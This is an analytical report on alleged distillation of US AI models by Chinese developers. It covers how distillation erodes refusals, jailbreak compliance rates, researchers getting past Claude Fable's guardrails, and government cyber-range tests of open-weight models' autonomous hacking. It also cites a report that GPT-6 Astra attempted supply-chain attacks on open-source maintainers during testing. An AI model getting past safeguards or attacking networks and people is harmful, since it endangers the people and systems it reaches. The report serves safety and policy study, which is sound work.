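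Recent restrictions may offer a better test of how much developers depend on distillation. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were blocking distillation more tightly, and The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) linked these blocks to delays in Z.AI's GLM-5.5. New US rules on overseas data centres arrived the same month, however, which makes the effect of the blocks hard to isolate. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, but that forecast covers only the loss of chips. The newsletter Interconnected predicts that losing distillation permanently would be a temporary setback for some developers, worst for independent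 companies and milder for large technology groups with plenty of their own data.

### The accusation about Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, a few days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had information "that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop the model. He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching quickly between ways of reaching American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. The September advisory repeats the distillation claim and says that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable data, but it doesn't give an amount.

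Outsiders had been able to use Claude Fable 5 for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot unveiled K3 in mid-July. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and took it offline three days later because of US export controls, according to iGeeksBlog's *Claude Fable 5 is returning after US export controls are lifted*. Access resumed on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

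Moonshot could have collected enough text in that time. At the rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba, it would have gathered about 1.9 million exchanges in the three days in June alone. But training takes longer, and Moonshot must have done most of K3's basic training before Fable was public. Fable's answers could have shaped only the final stages, when developers typically tune a model for coding and agent work.

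So Kratsios could be right about the distillation even if K3 owes little to it. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert judged that distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". He cited Moonshot's own estimate that changes to architecture and training had made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2. This is only an informed opinion, since Lambert had visited Moonshot and come away impressed by its team, and he wrote before the company released the weights. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, who had an obvious motive to accuse a cheaper competitor, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems.

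### The missing link to hacking and surveillance

Anthropic lists no offensive hacking or surveillance skills for DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax, and the agencies list none for those three companies or for Alibaba and StepFun. Much of the work the agencies describe is ordinary commercial work, such as customer service and legal writing. DeepSeek's censorship-related prompts come closest to serving state control, but they are about what a chatbot may discuss. The advisory's summary presents distillation as a threat to American "technological leadership", which is mostly an economic and strategic concern.

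This absence is less reassuring than it looks, because skill at repairing code carries over to attacking it, and an automated intruder has to operate tools over many steps. Anthropic made this connection in its June letter, which described distillation as a way to speed up China's progress towards the abilities of Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The coding and agent skills that MiniMax and Alibaba allegedly sought would be useful to an attacker even if neither company ever asked Claude about an exploit.

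Safeguards on the teacher model should also limit how much explicit hacking material a developer can collect, by refusing requests for it. But users can sometimes get past these safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the June export controls came after Amazon researchers got past Fable's guardrails and exposed the cyber capabilities of the underlying Mythos model. Kratsios had already alleged in his April memo, quoted by ASIS International, that distillers used such techniques to expose proprietary information. Axios reported that British and American government testers had found K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models, so if Moonshot tried this with Fable, K3 shows little sign of it.

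Better evidence of state interest comes from outside the six companies. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patent applications and found that several institutions linked to the military had used the outputs of American models to train their own systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, describes Chinese research aimed at hiding distillation from the company that runs the teacher model and concealing the student model's origins afterwards. In these cases the state's own researchers did the distilling, so they didn't need DeepSeek or an open release. A crackdown focused on six commercial developers could easily miss them.

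### Interests and replies

Everyone who has commented on this dispute has something to gain. Moonshot and its peers sell cheaper substitutes for Anthropic's products, and Osmonbekov (2026) linked the Alibaba accusation to Anthropic's plans for a stock-market listing and to doubts that it could defend its lead. The government's findings are not fully independent of the companies' either. Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly supported the investigation behind the advisory, and nobody outside government can tell how much of it relies on their logs. The administration also wanted leverage. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that Kratsios's April memo came weeks before President Trump travelled to Beijing to seek economic concessions. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

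The accusations may still be true, but they have mostly been made to legislators and the press, where nobody can compel the accusers to produce their logs. A Chinese specialist in intellectual-property compliance told Caixin Global that American companies preferred lobbying to lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

The companies that opposed broad restrictions have their own interests in the issue. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, signed a letter urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised data collection. Nvidia sells chips that open models run on. Two weeks after the letter, Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and publicly described its use of distillation in training.

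Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter. The Chinese embassy called the April memo's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. China's Ministry of Commerce replied at more length after the accusation about K3, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). It said the claims lacked evidence and a legal basis, and pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. It also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

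The timing argument is somewhat persuasive for K3, but distillation could still have happened in the last weeks of training. The double-standard argument is weaker. American companies do train on Chinese models, as Nvidia does with DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's licence allows this, while Anthropic's terms forbid training on its models. The ministry did not address the fake accounts, which are the hardest of Anthropic's allegations to excuse.

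### Which of these models anyone can download

Most of the models the agencies name are open-weight. DeepSeek published V3 and R1, MiniMax published M2, and Moonshot published K2 and K3. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that the only condition K2's licence added to the MIT licence was that very large commercial users had to display the model's name. That condition would not deter an intelligence service from using the model.

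Alibaba is a partial exception. It has published many Qwen models but, as Lambert notes, it usually kept the largest ones closed until it announced open weights for Qwen3.8 in July. The agencies accuse it of improving the Qwen "family" but do not identify particular versions, so some of the improved models may have been available only through Alibaba's own service.

The open models, at least, were both distilled and released, and a state could have downloaded any of them. It is much less certain that distillation gave these models abilities they would otherwise have lacked. The uncertainty may grow, because strong open models can now serve as teachers themselves. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* gives this as a reason why a developer no longer needs access to Claude or GPT to distill. A model trained on K3's answers might indirectly carry traces of Fable, even if its developer never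 had an Anthropic account.

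## Experiments on what a distilled copy keeps and loses

Researchers can distill smaller models and test them before and after distillation. These experiments bear on the first two steps of Anthropic's argument, that capabilities carry over to a copy and that safeguards do not. Outsiders cannot run a similar experiment on Kimi K3, because they cannot retrain it without Fable's answers to see what it would lose.

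### From copied style to copied reasoning

Early results suggested that ChatGPT was hard to copy cheaply. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, largely from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Crowd workers, however, rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

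The imitation models resembled ChatGPT mostly in style. On a test of factual questions, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT and 15% afterward. When the researchers instead trained the same model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions of that kind, it scored 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%. Imitation helped almost only on tasks that the copied answers covered.

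*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, reported much better results. DeepSeek fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. For comparison, it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
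| MATH-500 (maths problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

DeepSeek had better base models and far more data than the 2023 researchers. It also owned the teacher model, R1, so it could train on R1's full reasoning. American companies usually hide their models' full reasoning from customers.

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, however, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning usually beat distillation in small models, and that combining the two worked best. Their result may differ because their teacher models were smaller, with at most 14 billion parameters compared with R1's 671 billion. A developer with enough chips would probably use both methods, which fits Lambert's description of distillation as a shortcut.

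*The Distillation Game* (2026) is closer to the actual dispute because its teachers were closed commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The student was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. On school-level word problems, it scored 3% after training on only questions and final answers, and 52% to 55% after training on the teachers' worked solutions. On harder maths, the worked solutions raised its score from 11% to between 12% and 16%. The student may be too small to make use of the teachers' solutions to these harder problems.

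### Agent skills

Breaking into a network is more like long command-line work than a maths exam. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested how well command-line skill transfers from teacher models to students. They recorded four teachers solving the same command-line tasks, kept 8,100 successful sessions from each, and trained two Qwen students on them. They then evaluated the teachers and students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of command-line tasks.

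| Teacher | Teacher's own score | 8-billion-parameter student | 32-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Claude performed best on the tasks, but the students trained on its sessions did worst. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how the teacher models approached the tasks. Claude finished a task in 3.8 turns on average, while DeepSeek's model took 7.3 and often inspected a file before changing it, so its students were trained on the checking as well as the solution. When the researchers left some of those checks out of the training signal, the larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 17.2%. Leaving out the same number of turns at random lowered it by only 1.5 points. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 2,500 failed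 DeepSeek sessions even outperformed one trained on 8,100 successful Claude sessions.

Before this training, the larger student scored roughly 3.5%. Training on Claude's sessions closed about a fifth of its gap to Claude, while training on DeepSeek's closed almost half of its much smaller gap to DeepSeek. This is some evidence against the view that Chinese developers need the best American model as a teacher, though 8,100 sessions is very few compared with the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax.

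More data gives better results. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) collected over 200,000 recorded sessions of software work. The student models resolved 61.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real bug reports, and 36.8% in the harder SWE-bench Pro. The teachers were a MiniMax model and a Qwen model. If the accusations against the developers of those two models are right, some of what the students learned may have come originally from Claude.

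Small students can also fail in ways their teachers don't. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter student of GPT-4.1 that kept repeating nearly identical web searches on a task where its teacher made steady progress. A model that repeated itself this way during a cyberattack would make little progress. Larger students may well avoid the problem, but none of these experiments shows how much K3 gained from distillation, because K3 has nearly ninety times as many parameters as the largest Qwen student in the command-line tests.

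### Refusals before and after distillation

A student model trained on a teacher's answers also learns to imitate any refusals among them, even if nobody intended it. Gudibande and colleagues found that training students on more ChatGPT data made the students' writing less toxic, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does.

The teacher rarely refuses prompts about ordinary coding, and the usual method for training agents discards the few refusals that occur because it keeps only sessions in which the teacher reached the correct final answer.

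Distillation can also weaken a student model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, took three small models with refusal training and distilled larger models of the same families into them, using only harmless instructions. They then measured how often each student complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench test.

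| Student | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmless data damaged Qwen as much as distillation did, so part of the loss seems to come from further training of any kind. The format of the training data also mattered a lot. The table shows the format in which distillation did the most harm, but with another format Qwen's compliance stayed at 17.8%. The experiment used the teachers' probabilities, which an outsider distilling Claude would not have.

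Refusal rates can miss some of the damage. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) tested models on questions about stereotypes and let them decline to answer. In models that had refused consistently, the overall refusal rate barely changed after training. But these models gave stereotyped answers to some questions they had previously refused, more often after distillation than after ordinary fine-tuning.

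Refusals can be hard to copy, even on purpose. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 jailbreak prompts (attempts to get past a model's refusals) in ten languages. They then trained three student models on the mostly safe replies, expecting the students to become safer.

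All three models gave unsafe answers to more jailbreak prompts after training on o1-mini's replies. The share rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for a Gemma model and from 5.7% to 8.3% for a Qwen model, but a Llama model's small rise was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the increase to borderline replies, in which o1-mini answered carefully rather than refusing outright. An automated judge classified about a third of the replies as borderline, and removing them from the training data reduced or even reversed the increase.

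*SafeSteer* (2026) had more success with a teacher model that refused nearly everything, including harmless requests. Its students learned the teacher's caution without learning to refuse harmless requests. Developers can therefore give a distilled model some refusals if they want to, and Anthropic's phrase "unlikely to retain" fairly describes models whose developers make no effort to do so.

### Safeguards that stay on the server

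Distillation cannot copy the filters and monitoring around a closed model, because they are separate programs on the company's servers. When a filter blocks an answer, the person collecting data gets an error message or nothing, and the answers that get through don't show how the filter decided.

DeepSeek put 1,120 sensitive questions to R1, with and without the risk-control system it had built around the model. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of them by itself and to 8.5% with the system running. When the testers added jailbreaks, the figures were 85.9% and 4.3%. People who download R1 get the model without the system. DeepSeek advises developers who build services on open models to add comparable controls, but a state hacking unit has no reason to do so.

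### How Chinese models respond to harmful requests

In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them itself, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so its result is good evidence of what a self-hosting user would get. It is weaker evidence of how carefully DeepSeek trained the model compared with its American rivals, because closed models can have filters around them that a downloaded model lacks.

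The 94% cannot be attributed to distillation either. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek denies deliberately using OpenAI's output in the last phase of V3's pretraining, but concedes that some of the web pages it collected contained many OpenAI-generated answers. The denial does not cover later stages of training, where copied answers would help most. Even if DeepSeek copied answers in those stages, it could still have added stronger refusals afterwards.

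Other developers accused of distillation have done better on this point. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even under jailbreaks, but it never refused on ten exploit-development tasks without a malicious framing. *Security Stress Test*, by the research group FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request but that its refusals were brittle. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks in tests by the British and American institutes.

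The variation suggests that each developer's choices matter more than whether it used distillation. UK AISI warns that people who have the weights can remove any refusals a developer trains in. CAISI therefore treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

### Did Claude's filters keep hacking skill out of Kimi K3?

A teacher model's filters might still weaken a student trained on its answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a possible reason why K3 scored only 32% on exploit development, where the leading American models averaged 76%, despite doing well on general tests. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but very few exploits.

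The hypothesis deserves serious attention because, if it is right, distillation fails to transfer one of the skills that Anthropic warns about most, and a filter on a closed model also limits what models distilled from it can do.

Gudibande and colleagues' results on factual questions support this, since their student models improved only on what the copied answers covered. The test conditions are also consistent with it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared K3 with American models whose outer safeguards the testers had switched off, so those models showed abilities that Moonshot could not easily have drawn out of the public versions. K3's own refusals don't explain its low score, because they did not prevent it from trying.

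There are at least two other explanations. Moonshot may have given K3 less practice on hacking tasks than American developers give their models. Or it may have had too little computing power for the long reinforcement learning that difficult tasks require, in which case K3 would also do less well on many tasks besides exploits.

The results for GLM-5.2 support these rival explanations. The joint advisory accuses Z.AI of distilling Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, so filtering should have held back GLM-5.2's hacking ability as well. But when the model came out in June 2026, CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of a model from December 2025 and its hacking ability similar to that of one from February 2026, which means it lagged less in hacking than it did overall.

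GLM-5.2 also did badly on PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs between programming languages, a task there is no safety reason to block. It scored 41.7%, compared with 78.0% for GPT-5.5. On exploit development, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, so GLM-5.2 reached a little over half of GPT-5.5's score on both. GLM-5.2 was further behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview on exploits than on translation, so filtering could still be a partial cause of its low exploit score.

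Results from Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, are inconclusive. When CAISI tested it in November 2025, it matched GPT-5 on one test of general knowledge but scored 7 points lower on software repair and 34 points lower on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Fable's filters cannot have caused that gap, because Fable did not exist yet, though filters on older models might have contributed. K2 Thinking trailed Claude Opus 4 by only 7 points on Cybench and 10 points on software repair, so whether it looks unusually weak at hacking depends on which American model it is compared with.

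On balance, filtering looks more like a possible contributor than the main cause. The explanations do make different predictions:

| Explanation | Equally hard programming with no security content | What should narrow the gap in exploit development |
|---|---|---|
| Filters withheld the answers | Little or no gap | Training on the same teacher's unfiltered answers |
| Less practice on hacking tasks | Little or no gap | More hacking practice, even without a teacher |
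| Less computing power | A similar gap | More reinforcement learning of every kind |

Running K3 on PortBench would be a cheap first step. A wide gap would point to computing power or some other general weakness, while a narrow one would leave the other two explanations possible. Separating those two would take a controlled experiment. Researchers would train two copies of one base model on the same number of answers from the same teacher, with the teacher's filters on for one copy and off for the other. Both copies would then get identical reinforcement learning, with no extra hacking practice. If the copy with the filtered teacher did worse on exploits but not on ordinary programming, the filters would be the cause. Repeating the experiment with hacking practice for both copies would show how easily a developer can make up for the missing answers.

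Anthropic could run this experiment, and perhaps the two government institutes could too, as they have already tested American models with the outer safeguards turned off. Moonshot could not, because it has no access to an unfiltered Claude.

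## Tests of open-weight models on hacking tasks

Kimi K3 scored poorly on exploits. AISI and CAISI have tested the hacking skills of several downloadable models. The Chinese ones all come from developers accused of distillation, but the tests can't show how much of the models' skill came from Claude or GPT.

### How far open models trailed in mid-2026

In July 2026 AISI published its first public estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and for each it looked for an older closed model with similar results. The gap is the time between the closed model's release and the open-weight model's release.

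The first set of tests had 70 short tasks, each requiring a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. AISI grades these tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them.

| Grade | Experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
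| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In all four difficulty grades, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was level with Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The top grade, expert, had only eight tasks, so the similar results there are weak evidence.

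The second test was a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to do everything else without help. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best hacking models even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore lagged more than seven months behind the best models on the range, so AISI's headline estimate of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 better.

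The gap between open and closed models had probably narrowed, since UK AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found lags of 6 to 10 months. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched all predate April 2026, when AISI saw some of its largest jumps in performance, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to AISI, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. AISI warned that its estimate of the gap was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat that jump.

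A lag in months also doesn't directly measure a gap in ability. AISI tracks how long a task, measured in human working time, leading models can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the lag translates into task length as follows:

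4 months behind: 2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8 times shorter tasks

7 months behind: 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8 times shorter tasks

If closed models start improving faster, as they seem to have done that spring, a lag of the same number of months means a bigger gap in ability.

It isn't clear why the lag was longer on the range than on the short tasks. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suggested that open models can look strong but generalise less well than closed models. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. AISI was more cautious. It could not tell from its results whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for one step or because it lost track of a long plan. It also had far fewer ranges than short tasks, so it treated the range results as weaker evidence.

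### What an attack costs

The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

These prices are per attempt, successful or not, and V4-Pro's cheap attempts made less progress. AISI therefore compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference. This comparison is fairer, but it excludes every task that either model failed even once.

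A hundred full runs would cost $8,500 with Opus, $4,600 with GLM-5.2 and $119 with V4-Pro. An intelligence service can easily afford any of these, so the price difference matters more to volunteers and small contractors.

A state that hosts V4-Pro privately wouldn't pay these prices. DeepSeek can charge so little partly because many customers share its machines, so a private run could cost far more than $1.19.

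### Kimi K3 and the problem of small samples

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking, but far behind the leading American models.

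One test, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Testers tell the model about each flaw, and the model has to turn it into a working exploit in stages. Early stages include crashing the program, and the last is running any code on the target. K3 scored 32% without completing an exploit, because models get credit for the early stages. GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

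| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Exploits giving full control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3's one complete run is important because it shows that a downloadable model could take over a small, weakly defended network by itself. It is poor evidence of how often K3 would succeed. Suppose K3 had a true success rate of only 0.25%. It would still succeed at least once in ten runs about 2.5% of the time:

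1 − 0.9975^10 ≈ 0.025

Now suppose the true rate were 44.5%. K3 would then have one success or none about 2.5% of the time:

0.555^10 + 10 × 0.445 × 0.555^9 ≈ 0.025

By the usual statistical convention, one success in ten attempts is compatible with any true success rate from well under 1% to about 45%.

K3's average step makes a completion rate near 45% seem unlikely. If one run reached step 32 and all ten averaged 17, the other nine averaged about 15, so K3 usually stopped less than halfway through. In April, Mythos Preview had completed three of its ten runs and averaged 22 steps, so its seven incomplete runs averaged about 18. K3 in July was probably somewhat worse than Mythos Preview in April, but ten runs each are too few to be sure.

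Zero successes in 41 also leaves room for doubt. If K3 could complete 7% of such exploits, it would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty:

0.93^41 ≈ 0.05

A 7% success rate could be useful to a state, because a unit with 100 known flaws to try would get about seven working exploits and might need only one. This estimate assumes the 41 flaws are equally hard, though. All of them are in one piece of software that Google defends heavily, so K3 might do much better against a neglected office router.

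However, the gap between K3 and the leading American models on ExploitBench is too large to be due to chance. If K3 had also succeeded about half the time, the probability of it failing 41 times in a row would have been about one in a trillion.

CAISI also combines results from several benchmarks into a single score that allows for the difficulty of each task. On this scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves 20% of some set of tasks has odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. With 400 more points:

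new odds = 0.25 × 10 = 2.5

new success rate = 2.5 / (1 + 2.5) ≈ 71%

The same 400 points would raise a 2% success rate to 17% but a 90% rate only to 99%. A large lead on this scale therefore makes little practical difference against targets that both models can usually break. K3's place on the scale is especially uncertain because CAISI had to estimate it from ExploitBench alone.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

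Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. Moonshot released it in October 2026 and published the weights in November. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more computing power spent on the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. It is the same size as K3, so it is no easier to host.

In December, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new ranges with better defences than The Last Ones. The first, Doing Life, simulates a small company that follows basic security guidance. The company has antivirus software on every machine and has disabled weaker login methods (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026).

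*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the Doing Life network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model could break into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range.

Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and two in ten with a rate from 3% to 56%, so one model could be several times more reliable than the other without the test showing it. But the two models also got similar results on the harder networks, which makes a very large gap less likely.

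The result puts the lag at four to five months, depending on whether one counts to K3.1 Pro's release or to the release of its weights. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. This is more worrying than the similar number in July because Mythos 5 came after the jump of April 2026, and an open-weight model had now made that jump too, about half a year later.

K3.1 Pro's results also weaken some explanations for K3's weakness. Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to well-known benchmarks at the expense of more general ability, but Moonshot could hardly have tuned K3.1 Pro to networks that AISI had only recently built. The Decoder suggested that Claude's filters had kept hacking skill out of K3. That explanation also looks less important now that further training has given K3.1 Pro so much of this skill, although the training could have included hacking practice or another model's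 answers.

K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, even without modification. Mythos 5 had its safeguards switched off for the test, which customers cannot do. This allows a fair comparison of skill, but attackers have to choose between the models as they are available to them. For an attacker who cannot get past the safeguards on closed models, K3.1 Pro may be the best hacking model available, and its marginal risk is the difference between it and the next-best open model. An attacker who can get past them has stronger options in closed models newer than Mythos 5, so K3.1 Pro mainly adds secrecy.

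Each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed attempts on Doing Life cost as much as successful ones, each captured network cost $42 / 0.3 = $140, which even a small group could easily afford.

### The closed frontier in December 2026

A week before the K3.1 Pro results, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy without one, and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

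| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | None | – | – |

Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence despite the small sample, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would manage that less than 5% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not previously seen on its ranges.

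The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that both models had their safeguards disabled, so the public could not expect the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The error made the network somewhat easier to attack than AISI intended, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two newer OpenAI models and GPT-5.6 Sol, unless only the newer models found it.

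Frontier models have improved just as much on exploits. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with K3's 32% in July. The 100% probably overstates GPT-6 Astra's ability, because it scored only 39% on a version of the test built from flaws of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, but the model's training data may also have included descriptions of the older ones. If so, K3's 32% may be too high as well.

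The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, using real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% of each of these groups. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty grades are evidently rough. Neither model solved any challenge in the top group, called Elite, so even the best closed models have had limits.

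AISI's results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, defenders will have until between mid-March and mid-June 2027 to prepare before anyone could download a model of similar ability. Martin reports that the NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027. Both forecasts depend on Chinese developers keeping up their pace, which new chip restrictions and tighter blocks on distillation could slow.

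### How the ranges differ from real networks

Nobody defended these simulated networks during the attacks. On The Last Ones, models also faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI cautions that success on the new ranges doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network.

This matters a great deal for espionage, where a state often wants to stay inside a network undetected for months. It can also make repeated attempts less useful in a real network than on a range. A model with a 10% chance of success per run has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs on a range (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). In a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and ruin the other nine.

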